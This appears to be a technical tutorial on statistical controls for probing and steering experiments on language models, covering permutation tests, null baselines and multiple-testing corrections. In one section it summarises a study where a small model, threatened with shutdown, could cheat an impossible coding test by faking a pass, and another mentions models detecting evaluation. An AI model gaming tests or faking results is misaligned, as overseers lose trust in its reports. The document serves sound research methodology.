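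*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied this baseline to the line of research that the neurofeedback study examined. The original experiment split sentences into two groups by their hidden states and asked Llama-3.1-8B to learn the grouping from labelled examples, a task that seemed to require access to those states. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on averaged layer-0 embeddings, using as many examples as the model had received. For groups based on the main axis of variation in the hidden states, the probes matched or exceeded the model's accuracy.

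For groups based on a trained probe, the researchers randomly reassigned the ethical labels before fitting it. (This is separate from using scrambled labels as a statistical null.) The new direction still grouped hidden states, but in a way unrelated to right and wrong. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group. This shows that the model needed only to recognise the meaning of the sentences to succeed with the original labels. It does not prove that the model lacks access to its hidden states, since an arbitrary direction may be too hard to learn from a few examples.

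A second case used prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, for instance by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three levels of "belief" its hidden states showed. Singh and colleagues gave a probe only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", with nothing to indicate a conflict. On the measure for the answer learned in training, the probe was more accurate than the model, at 0.50 against 0.46 for Llama-3-70B and 0.57 against 0.48 for Gemma-3-27B. The researchers suspect that the probe picks up simple properties such as how common a name is.

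Some models can report when a researcher has added a concept's direction to their hidden states. In their third experiment, Singh and colleagues included trials with no edit, in which the prompt imitated one by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as edits too. When offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model reliably distinguished these trials from real edits. The models' reports are consistent with detecting that something is unusual, whatever its source.

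A shift can also be larger than the baseline explains. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) trained probes to identify the kind of thinking a question demands, from recalling a fact to creating something new. The probes were about 90% accurate, while baselines that used only vocabulary did better than chance but much worse than the probes. Question length was roughly balanced across the categories. Vocabulary alone therefore does not explain the probes' success, though something that depends on word order or context, such as the topic of a whole sentence, still might.

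### Leaving out a whole condition

Ordinary cross-validation holds out some examples from every condition, so a probe can score well by detecting which condition an example came from. To prevent this, the researcher fits the direction on all conditions but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each condition has been left out once.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a self-published study of Gemma-2-2B, shows how large the difference can be. The model faced an impossible coding test on its last attempt, under threat of shutdown, and could cheat by faking a pass. There were 17 conditions, which combined three versions of the scenario with different steering settings. Probes read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model would go on to cheat:

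| What the test held out | AUC |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the runs | 0.80–0.90 |
| One of three batches of data | 0.71–0.82 |
| One whole condition | 0.49–0.52 |

Cheating rates varied widely between conditions, and that variation alone is enough to give a probe a high score. For example, two conditions in the study had 50 runs each and cheating rates of 56% and 4%. A probe that only distinguishes between these two conditions would predict cheating with an AUC of 0.81.

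The same procedure gave AUCs of 0.65 to 0.80 for labels describing how the model framed its task, so the test could be passed. The arithmetic of the two conditions does not depend on this evidence, which is limited. The results come from one small model and one author, the two AI judges that labelled the responses agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, and the post carries an automated rejection notice from LessWrong.

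A larger study, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), found a smaller drop. Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts in 18 datasets with 105,000 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could get the right answer by identifying the dataset, which a separate classifier could do with up to 96.6% accuracy. The gap remained in datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and found a similar drop, from 0.998 to 0.918 for the best probe.

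*Latent Undertow* also shows why a report should include the scores for each condition. One nonlinear probe had an average AUC of 0.844 within the left-out datasets, but only 0.747 when the researchers pooled its scores. The probe ranked prompts fairly well within each dataset, but the scale of its scores shifted from one dataset to the next, so a fixed threshold would have worked badly.

The held-out condition must not contain training items in a new form. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts in plain text and tested them on encoded prompts. The encoded prompts were versions of the training prompts, so the AUROC of 0.985 was weaker evidence than it seemed that the model still represented harm after encoding. The stricter procedure trains on half the plain-text prompts and tests on encoded versions of the other half, over 200 random splits. It also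 scores encoded versions of the training half, because training on less data could lower the AUROC by itself. The researcher in the invented example should likewise hold out both a wording and the tasks that go with it.

### When a control removes too much

Matching prompts to remove a confound can also remove the claimed state. For example, a model can't infer that it is being tested from a prompt that contains no signs of a test. The same problem arises when matching emotional tone to test for distress, or formality to test whether the model has adopted a professional role.

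*Emotion steering moves cheat* derives directions for "authorised action" from pairs of stories about AI agents acting with or without permission. Steering with directions from two sets of 100 pairs changed the cheating rate by 18 and 32 percentage points. Steering with a direction from 50 pairs matched for emotional tone changed it by 3 points (95% interval −10 to +17). The author suspects that the matching removed the signal, but the matched set was also half the size, so the difference could be due to noise. Testing 50 unmatched pairs would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

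Fixing the response can also remove part of what sustains the state. If recognising a test makes a model write more cautiously, and cautious writing keeps the projection high, then a prefilled response prevents the model's own text from maintaining the state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* defends using prefilled responses because people in neurofeedback experiments also learn to change their brain activity while looking at a fixed image, and because earlier work found shifts on prefilled text. But those earlier shifts may reflect what the model was preparing to write before the researchers replaced its text, so they do not show that a model can control its hidden states independently of what it writes.

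The features that need to match across conditions depend on the claim. Features that the researcher chose for convenience, such as length and layout, should always match. Features that the state produces should match only if she claims that the state exists apart from them. For her claim about being tested, she can report the gap twice, once with free responses and once with an identical prefilled response. If the gap is 0.6 with free responses and close to zero with the prefilled one, the evidence supports a change in what the model writes but not a separate internal state.

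## Shuffled-label, random-direction and random-network baselines

Control prompts account for the ordinary causes of a shift, but they do not show how large a shift the analysis would report if the labels were meaningless. Fitting a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions always finds some difference. A null baseline repeats the analysis where the claimed effect cannot exist, which shows how much of the result comes from the fitting itself.

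### Why a fitted direction separates meaningless groups

A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, provided the points are not in a row. With four points, some groupings are impossible. In $D$ dimensions the limit is $D+1$ points. (The width is $D$ here, to keep it apart from Cohen's $d$.) A linear probe has to satisfy one equation for each prompt,

$$h_i \cdot w + b = y_i$$

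and when it has at least as many adjustable numbers as there are prompts, a solution exists for any labels $y_i$, barring coincidences such as duplicate prompts. At a width of 4,096, a probe can therefore classify 120 prompts perfectly even if a coin toss decided every label. Some datasets are more lopsided still. One analysis in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which applies label shuffling to models of brain recordings, has 38,912 numbers for each participant.

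A difference in means does not solve these equations, but it also guarantees a gap on its own data. The gap is $(\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot v = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_0 \rVert$, which is a length and so cannot be negative. If the hidden states were pure noise, with equal spread in every coordinate and $n$ prompts in each group, the effect size on the fitting data would be about

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}}$$

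With 60 prompts per group and a width of 4,096, noise alone gives a $d$ of 11.7. On new prompts, this $d$ would average zero. Real hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions, so a smaller effective number of dimensions should replace $D$. Even if that number is only 50, noise gives a $d$ of 1.3, about twice the 0.6 in the invented example.

Measuring the gap on new prompts removes this guarantee, but a null baseline is still needed because wording differences alone can produce a gap along many directions.

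In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes of grammar. They gave every word a random label, the same each time the word occurred, and measured how well a probe learned the labels. If it learned them well, it could memorise words, so its accuracy on real grammatical categories was weaker evidence that the activations encode those categories. Because each word keeps its label, a probe can apply what it memorised to new sentences. Labels shuffled afresh for each prompt follow no such rule, so they show what the analysis returns by chance rather than how well the probe can memorise.

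### The permutation test

A permutation test compares the real result with results from scrambled labels. Suppose that the researcher built her direction from 40 matched pairs of prompts, separate from the 60 pairs on which she measured the gap. The test then runs as follows:

1. Fit the direction on the 40 pairs and compute the shift on the 60 held-out pairs. Call it $T$.
2. For each of the 40 pairs, toss a coin. On heads, swap the "evaluation" and "user" labels within the pair.
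3. Refit the direction from the new labels, with the same recipe at the same site.
4. Project the 60 held-out pairs onto the new direction, keep their true labels, and compute the shift $T_b$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $B$ times.
6. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the true labelling, which is itself one of the possible labellings. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, $T$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values, so the chance of a $p$ at or below 0.05 is at most 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this guarantee holds for any $B$. The number of shuffles only determines how small $p$ can get.

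The researcher's shift is 0.6. Suppose that 41 of 999 shuffles produce a shift of at least 0.6. Then $p = 42/1000 = 0.042$. With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible value is $1/20 = 0.05$, and only if no shuffle reaches 0.6. One that does raises $p$ to 0.10. If 4.1% of shuffles reach 0.6, as here, the chance that at least one of 19 does so is about 55%, so a small $B$ would often hide her result. (Her 0.042 is itself too low, because she chose layer 20 for its wide gap. Each shuffle would have to repeat the search over layers, as the largest-statistic method does.)

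A stricter significance threshold requires more null draws. In *SteerCheck*, a procedure for auditing steering experiments, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) first drew 100 null directions of each of three kinds. After correction for the three comparisons, the smallest $p$ they could obtain was 0.0297, above their threshold of 0.01. They needed at least 299 draws of each kind and used 320.

The number of pairs also limits how small $p$ can be. Four pairs allow only 16 labellings, so $p$ cannot fall below 0.0625 however many shuffles the researcher runs. The 16 pairs used by Heidari and colleagues allow 65,536. When the number of labellings is manageable, a researcher can try all of them instead of a random sample. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) did this in one analysis with 12 image grids, which have 4,096 combinations of swaps.

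Refitting on shuffled labels usually takes little compute. For a difference in means, swapping the labels of a pair only reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so the language model doesn't have to run again. Probes fitted by linear regression have a similar shortcut. Their held-out predictions are the product of the labels and a matrix that depends only on the hidden states, so each shuffle takes a single multiplication. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses this shortcut to test whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 2,000 texts and 24 layers take a few seconds on a laptop. The shortcut does not work for logistic probes.

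Step 4 keeps the true labels on the held-out pairs, which makes the test harder to pass. If the researcher swapped those labels too, the held-out differences would largely cancel. Her within-pair differences have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so if the differences along the refitted directions were similar, random swaps would produce mean shifts centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Her shift of 0.6 would then give the smallest possible $p$. But a direction fitted to meaningless labels could also pass this easier test if it happened to point towards some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

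Neither version shows why the labels matter. A direction that represents only the word "evaluation" could pass both, so the control prompts are still necessary.

### Mistakes that invalidate the test

A researcher might fit the direction, then shuffle the labels on the same prompts and recompute the gap without refitting. In the pure-noise example, the real labels give a $d$ of 11.7 and the shuffled ones give values around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so this test would give noise the smallest possible $p$ every time. Keeping the vectors fixed is valid when the labels weren't used to make them, as in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, or when the labels belong to held-out prompts.

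Labels need to be shuffled across the units that received the condition. If the condition was assigned by prompt, shuffling labels across individual tokens makes chance gaps look too small, because tokens within a response resemble one another. Suppose the researcher has 24,000 generated tokens from 120 responses, arranged in 60 pairs. If single tokens have a standard deviation of 2, shuffling their labels gives chance gaps of about 0.03. If the differences between paired responses have a standard deviation of 0.8, the true standard error is about 0.10. A gap of 0.1 is then unremarkable, but a token-level shuffle would place it almost four standard deviations from zero.

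Shuffling labels across matched pairs, rather than within them, adds differences between tasks to the null distribution and loses the benefit of matching. Shuffling too freely can also remove an ordinary cause that the null should keep. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* compared how two models arrange the same words and shuffled words only among others of equal length, so any agreement due to length alone also appeared in the null.

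After each shuffle of the labels, the analysis should repeat every step that used them, including any choice of layer or regularisation strength, and keep other settings the same. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) kept the hidden states fixed and reran its whole protocol on the same 20 train–test splits for each shuffle.

### Building the nulls

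The permutation test shuffles the labels. Other baselines use a random direction or a random network, but neither controls for everything.

| Null | What a comparison with it tests | What it leaves unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled-label direction | Whether the fitting procedure gives the same shift without meaningful labels | Its closeness to the real direction, which varies from draw to draw |
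| Isotropic random direction | Whether almost any direction shows the shift | The fitting, and the uneven spread of real hidden states |
| Covariance-matched direction | Whether directions of typical variation show the shift | The fitting |
| Random rotation | Whether the result depends on particular coordinates | The fit between the hidden states and later layers |
| Reinitialised block | Whether that block's training contributes | The scale of the block's output, and the inputs to later layers |
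| Fully random network | Whether training contributes at all | The trained embeddings, and the scale and spread of hidden states |

An **isotropic random direction** is a vector of 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution, divided by its length. Two such directions are nearly perpendicular, since their cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, and this makes the null easy to beat. If the mean difference between the researcher's two conditions is a vector of length 6, an isotropic direction typically shows a gap of $6/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.09$. Her 0.6 exceeds this, but so would the gap along many directions that have nothing to do with tests.

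A few random draws are also not enough. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) compared steering vectors with three random vectors. The steering vectors produced the expected change in about 77% of prompts on average, while the random vectors ranged from 10% to 76%. With only three random draws, $p$ cannot be below 0.25.

A **covariance-matched direction** follows the spread of the real hidden states. There is no need to compute a covariance matrix with 16.8 million entries. Subtract the average from each recorded hidden state, multiply each result by its own random number from a bell curve, add them up and normalise:

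$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,(h_i - \bar{h}), \qquad v_{\text{null}} = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

If random directions are drawn to match the spread of the hidden states and one coordinate varies far more than the rest, nearly every draw points along that coordinate, so hundreds of draws amount to one direction and its opposite. If the hidden states come from both conditions, their spread also includes the difference between the conditions, which tilts the draws towards the real direction. Subtracting each condition's average from its hidden states first prevents this tilt.

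A **shuffled-label direction** comes from step 3 of the permutation test. When the property has more than two values, shuffling the labels also changes the structure of the data. Eftekharizadeh, whose hints could name any of up to seven options, randomly relabelled the options separately for each question. The shuffled data contained many pairings of options that the real data lacked. In 200 trial shuffles per fold, the shuffled pairings always linked all the options into one connected group, while the real pairings sometimes formed two or three separate groups. The shuffled fits therefore never lacked information that the real fit had, though the two datasets still differed in structure.

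A shuffled-label direction is usually a stricter null than a random direction because it goes through the same fitting procedure as the claimed direction. In one of Eftekharizadeh's interventions, the claimed direction had a clearly larger effect than a covariance-matched random direction, but a shuffled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect.

The shuffled-label baseline is strict partly because some shuffled directions remain close to the real one. Luo and colleagues measured this for a direction in Qwen3-14B meant to oppose sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They built the direction from 128 pairs and made 320 shuffled versions by randomly swapping labels within pairs. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The standard deviation of these cosines was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions.

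A short calculation explains the closeness. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two hidden states in pair $i$, and let $u$ be the real direction. Random swaps leave a remainder along $u$ that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of pairs. The length of the whole shuffled average shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio does not change:

$$\text{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\text{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

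Here rms is the root mean square over pairs. $A$ is large when each pair's difference lies mostly along the real direction, and collecting more pairs does not reduce $A$. For the sycophancy direction, $A$ was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. $A$ correlated at 0.979 with the simulated spread across 21 combinations of layer and dataset, all from two related Qwen series.

The permutation test is still valid despite this closeness, but its $p$-value supports a narrower conclusion. A shuffled direction with a cosine of 0.8 to the researcher's own shows a shift of about 0.48 from that overlap alone. Many of her 41 shuffles may be near-copies of her direction, and if so, they are poor evidence that unrelated directions perform as well as hers. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the distribution of cosines, which requires only the stored hidden states.

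A later experiment swapped exactly half the pairs in each block of 16. Balanced swaps cancel whatever all the pairs have in common, which should reduce the closeness. But they also exclude the true labelling from the possible relabellings, so the exact guarantee behind the $p$-value no longer holds.

A **random rotation** multiplies every hidden state $h$ by the same random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves lengths and angles. If the researcher keeps the original direction $v$, then $(Qh)\cdot v = h \cdot (Q^{\top}v)$, which is the projection of $h$ onto an isotropic random direction. If she refits the direction as a difference in means, it rotates with the data and every projection stays the same, so rotation can't serve as a null for a refitted direction. Rotation is informative for methods that depend on the original axes, such as reading single coordinates, and for tests that run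 the rest of the network on the rotated hidden state.

### Random networks

The remaining nulls keep the prompts and labels but discard some or all of what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins with the extreme case, a version of BERT, an early Google language model, with entirely random weights. The paper ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through this network and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. It then tested every principal component at every layer for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations were significant at 0.05. The paper deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and says the correlations would probably not survive such a correction.

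A simple probe on the same hidden states also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but it still gives each word its own vector, and averaging over the sentence preserves traces of which words occurred. A probe can learn from labelled examples to associate the traces of "terrible" with bad reviews. Its accuracy comes from the words and the labels, not from the network's training.

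The paper's appendix tests this formally, using the same formula for $p$ but with random networks in place of shuffled labels. Probes were trained on 1,000 IMDb sentences, using the trained BERT and each of 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from those on the random networks. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so the result is better read as a failure to show that BERT learned to represent sentiment than as proof that it didn't.

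In a second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already available from the token embeddings and survives processing by a random network.

A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and reinitialised all the transformer blocks. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null. So the model computes something about location, but most of what a probe finds was already in the embeddings. If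 the probes had been compared only with random guessing, all of it would have seemed to come from the model's processing.

For a narrower test, the researcher could redraw only the weights of block 20. If the gap at layer 20 survives, it came from earlier blocks through the residual stream. To test her broader claim, she would keep the embeddings, randomise all the blocks, and refit the direction in each random network. She should compare $d$, since random weights change the length of hidden states. A random network cannot write sensible responses, so she would have to feed it the real model's responses. Any difference in their wording would then count towards the null, as it should.

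### Three controls on one set of probes

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used several baselines together in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, a study of how models assign responsibility and blame. They trained probes in five models for five factors that psychologists consider important: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation. For the constructed scenarios, they tested each probe on a type of scenario left out of its training. Balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) approached 90% for intention and obligation in the larger models.

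They compared the probes with three alternatives:

- **Shuffled labels.** They permuted the training labels and kept the true test labels. Accuracy stayed near 50% in all five models.
- **Random projection.** They compressed each hidden state to 64 random combinations of its coordinates and retrained the probes. The original probes generally did better.
- **Words alone.** They trained a classifier on short character sequences from the scenario, with no access to the language model. The original probes beat it at most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but not consistently in the two smallest models.

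The shuffled-label result shows that the procedure does not produce accuracy by itself, for example by leaking test labels into training. It gives little evidence of what the probes detect, because a probe that responds to a telltale phrase would pass just as easily. Yu and colleagues state that the random projection is not a chance baseline. It preserves much of the original information, so a high score there would not count against the probe.

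The word-based classifier is the most informative of the three, but it was given only the scenario. The main probes used the hidden state just before the model gave its verdict, after it had written out its reasoning, which might have named the factors outright. In a further experiment, probes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, averaged 73.8%, compared with 71.1% at the verdict. The written reasoning therefore cannot be the only source of the probes' accuracy.

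### A permutation control that exposed a faulty estimator

Shuffling can also reveal that a formula is wrong. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, studied why telling a model that it loves a certain number changes which animal it names as its favourite. The experiment copied a hidden state from one number prompt (the donor) into another (the recipient) and measured whether the model's score for each animal followed the donor.

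The first estimator used subtraction. When Velmurugan matched the results with the wrong donors, where the effect should have vanished, the estimator failed the check, because the donor measure and the outcome both contained the recipient's score. The simplest estimator of this kind shows the problem. Let $z_d$, $z_r$ and $z_p$ be an animal's scores for the donor, the recipient and the patched run, and find the slope of

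$$z_p - z_r \quad \text{against} \quad z_d - z_r$$

If the copied state fully determines the answer, $z_p = z_d$ and the slope is 1. Replacing $z_d$ on the right with the score of an unrelated donor should give a slope of 0. But because $-z_r$ still appears on both sides, the slope is 0.5 if all the scores are independent and have equal variance, which makes a donor that was never used seem to have half the control.

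The replacement keeps the two influences apart:

$$z_p = \alpha + \beta z_d + \gamma z_r + \varepsilon$$

$\beta$ stayed near zero at every depth with mismatched donors. With the real donors, $\beta$ halfway through the network was 0.038 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.773 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Velmurugan changed the estimator before collecting any data from the larger model and kept the faulty version in the record.

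## Correcting for many tests and for dependent observations

A null baseline gives a $p$-value for one direction at one site, but researchers usually test many directions at many sites. Suppose the researcher in the invented example tests 5 candidate directions at 32 layers and 10 token positions, or 1,600 tests in all. Even if the two conditions did not differ, about 80 of these tests would give a $p$ below 0.05. Medicine, genetics and brain imaging have well-established methods for correcting this problem.

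These corrections account only for results that arise by chance. They do not rule out the cases that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls harder, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

### What each correction controls

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient measure, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If $R$ is the number of significant results and $V$ is how many of them are false, then

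$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

with $V/R$ counted as 0 when nothing is significant. If no effect is real, every positive is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is usually lower, so a method that controls only this rate can detect more real effects.

The choice depends on how much harm a false positive would do. If the researcher's conclusion depends on a single result, such as a gap at layer 20, she should control the family-wise error rate. If she wants a list of promising sites for later patching experiments, controlling the false discovery rate is enough, because a few false positives will only waste some time.

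| Method | Error rate | Condition | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise | None on how the tests are related | A handful of tests |
| Holm | Family-wise | None on how the tests are related | Anywhere Bonferroni would do |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery | Independent or positively dependent tests | Screening many sites |
| Largest statistic | Family-wise | Labels are exchangeable if there is no effect | One claim, many related tests |
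| Cluster permutation | Family-wise, for clusters | As above, with neighbours defined in advance | Weak effects across adjacent layers and tokens |

Bonferroni's method divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the researcher's threshold for 1,600 tests becomes $0.05/1600$, or about 0.00003. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, however closely the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. A permutation test with $B$ shuffles cannot give a $p$ below $1/(B+1)$, so she would need about 32,000 shuffles, and even then a result would pass only if no shuffle matched it.

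*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improves on the Bonferroni correction while keeping the same control of false positives. For $m$ tests, the method sorts the $p$-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, then the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, stopping at the first $p$-value that exceeds its threshold. In Holm's example of ten tests, four had no effect, four had very large effects and two had moderate ones. Bonferroni detected both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, and Holm's method detected both 56.5% of the time. The gain is small when few of the effects are real. After ten rejections among 1,600 tests, for example, the threshold has risen only from $0.05/1600$ to $0.05/1590$.

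Small errors in $p$-values matter more when there are many tests. Some software leaves out the 1 that the permutation formula adds to the numerator and denominator, so a result that no shuffle matches gets a $p$ of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a $p$ of zero even if none had an effect, and a $p$ of zero stays significant after any correction. With 999 shuffles, the researcher could expect one or two such zeros among her 1,600 tests.

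### Benjamini-Hochberg by hand

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the highest false discovery rate the researcher will accept. Every test up to rank $k$ counts as significant. Suppose that she tests one direction at every fourth layer and sets $q$ at 0.05:

| Rank | Layer | $p$ | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
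|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 28 | 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.090 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.350 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.620 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The first $p$-value to meet its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, reading up from the bottom, is at rank 4, so layers 20, 24, 16 and 28 are significant. Layer 16 is included even though its $p$-value of 0.021 is above its own threshold. Only layers 20 and 24 would be significant under Holm's method, only layer 20 under Bonferroni, and five layers without correction. The 5% is an average share of false positives over many repetitions of the experiment, so the share among these four layers could be very different, since a single false positive would make it 25%.

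Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two heart-attack treatments that made 15 comparisons without correction. The reduction in deaths had a $p$-value of 0.0095, which missed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. But it was the fourth-smallest of the 15 $p$-values, so it met their method's threshold of 0.0133 for that rank.

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof covered independent tests, but tests on neighbouring layers are dependent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended the proof to a form of positive dependence, which includes one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics with no negative correlations. Tests on neighbouring layers may well meet this condition, but tests on five candidate directions may not, since two of the directions could be nearly opposite. For any other dependence among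 $m$ tests, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide $q$ by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$. With 1,600 tests the sum is about 8, so a $q$ of 0.05 becomes about 0.006.

Adding tests that are certain to succeed also makes the procedure more lenient toward the other tests. If the researcher added eight such tests, such as whether hidden states differ between English and Chinese prompts, layer 12 would move from rank 5 of 8 to rank 13 of 16. Its threshold would rise from 0.031 to 0.041, and its $p$ of 0.040 would pass with no new evidence about layer 12. The tests in a family should therefore all address the same question.

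### The largest statistic

Bonferroni's method treats 32 near-copies of one test as harshly as 32 unrelated tests. A permutation test can learn from the data how closely the tests are related:

1. Shuffle the labels once and use that shuffle for every layer, position and direction.
2. Compute all 1,600 statistics and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. For each real statistic, count how many of the 999 recorded values are at least as large, add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is its corrected $p$-value.

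*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-scan statistics, explains that this works because at least one test gives a false positive exactly when the largest statistic exceeds the threshold. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) adds that no other statistic would work. Recording the second largest, for example, would ignore the chance of a larger value elsewhere. Applying each shuffle to all the tests preserves the correlations between them.

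999 shuffles are enough for this method because they estimate the distribution of a single number. The smallest possible corrected $p$ is 0.001, whether there are 32 tests or 1,600.

The researcher's earlier $p$ of 0.042 did not account for her search over 32 layers. Suppose the largest $d$ across the layers reaches 0.6 in 310 of the 999 shuffles. The corrected $p$ is then 0.311, and the gap at layer 20 is no longer significant. A Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.042 by 32 and cap the result at 1.

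The statistics need a common scale, such as $t$ or Cohen's $d$. Hidden states often have larger norms in later layers, so the largest raw projection would nearly always come from the last few layers. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* mentions the smallest $p$-value as an alternative to the largest statistic, but warns that permutation $p$-values are discrete. With 999 shuffles and 1,600 independent tests, about 80% of shuffles would reach the lowest possible $p$ in at least one test, so no corrected $p$ could fall much below 0.8.

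Permutation tests entered brain imaging in 1996, according to the primer *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002). They have done well in trials on real data. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* repeatedly divided normal mice into two arbitrary groups and compared their brain activity, so any difference it found was a false positive. Permutation tests always kept the family-wise error rate at the intended 5%. One method based on a theoretical distribution had a rate of 62%, although a version with a better-suited distribution could also achieve 5%. The researcher can run the same check by repeatedly splitting her user prompts into two random halves and counting how often her whole analysis finds a difference.

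### Clusters of neighbouring layers and tokens

A real shift may be weak at every site but extend over many layers and tokens. *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (2007) introduced a test for effects of this kind in recordings of brain activity, which vary over sensors and time. FieldTrip's *Cluster-based permutation tests on event-related fields*, a tutorial for a widely used software package, sets out the steps. With layers and tokens in place of sensors and time, they are:

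1. Compute a $t$-value for the difference between conditions at each layer and token.
2. Keep the sites where $t$ exceeds a threshold, such as 2.
3. Join kept sites into a cluster if they are next to each other, meaning that they are at the same token in adjacent layers or in the same layer at adjacent tokens.
4. Add up the $t$-values within each cluster and record the largest sum.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with shuffled labels and compare the real sum with the shuffled ones.

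With 60 pairs and 1,600 tests, a single site needs a $t$ of about 4.5 to pass Bonferroni. Twelve neighbouring sites with a $t$ of 2.5 each would all fail, but their $t$ values sum to 30, and shuffling the labels may rarely produce a cluster with a sum that large. The residual stream also carries chance differences from layer to layer, so shuffled data produce large clusters too, and comparing the real clusters with the shuffled ones accounts for this.

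The threshold in step 2 affects which effects the test can detect, but not its false positive rate. Lowering it makes the test better at detecting weak effects at many sites and worse at detecting strong effects at a few. The researcher should therefore fix the threshold in advance, along with the definition of neighbours. Her five directions have no natural order, so she should form clusters separately for each direction and record the largest cluster sum across all five. Her ten positions must be consecutive tokens, because otherwise adjacency would mean little.

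A significant cluster shows only that the data differ somewhere between the two conditions, because the test's null hypothesis is that they have the same distribution in both. FieldTrip warns against the common practice of treating the cluster as the location of the effect. If the cluster runs from layer 14 to layer 23, the researcher cannot conclude that the state begins at layer 14, because the cluster's edge depends on noise and on the threshold in step 2.

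### What belongs in the count

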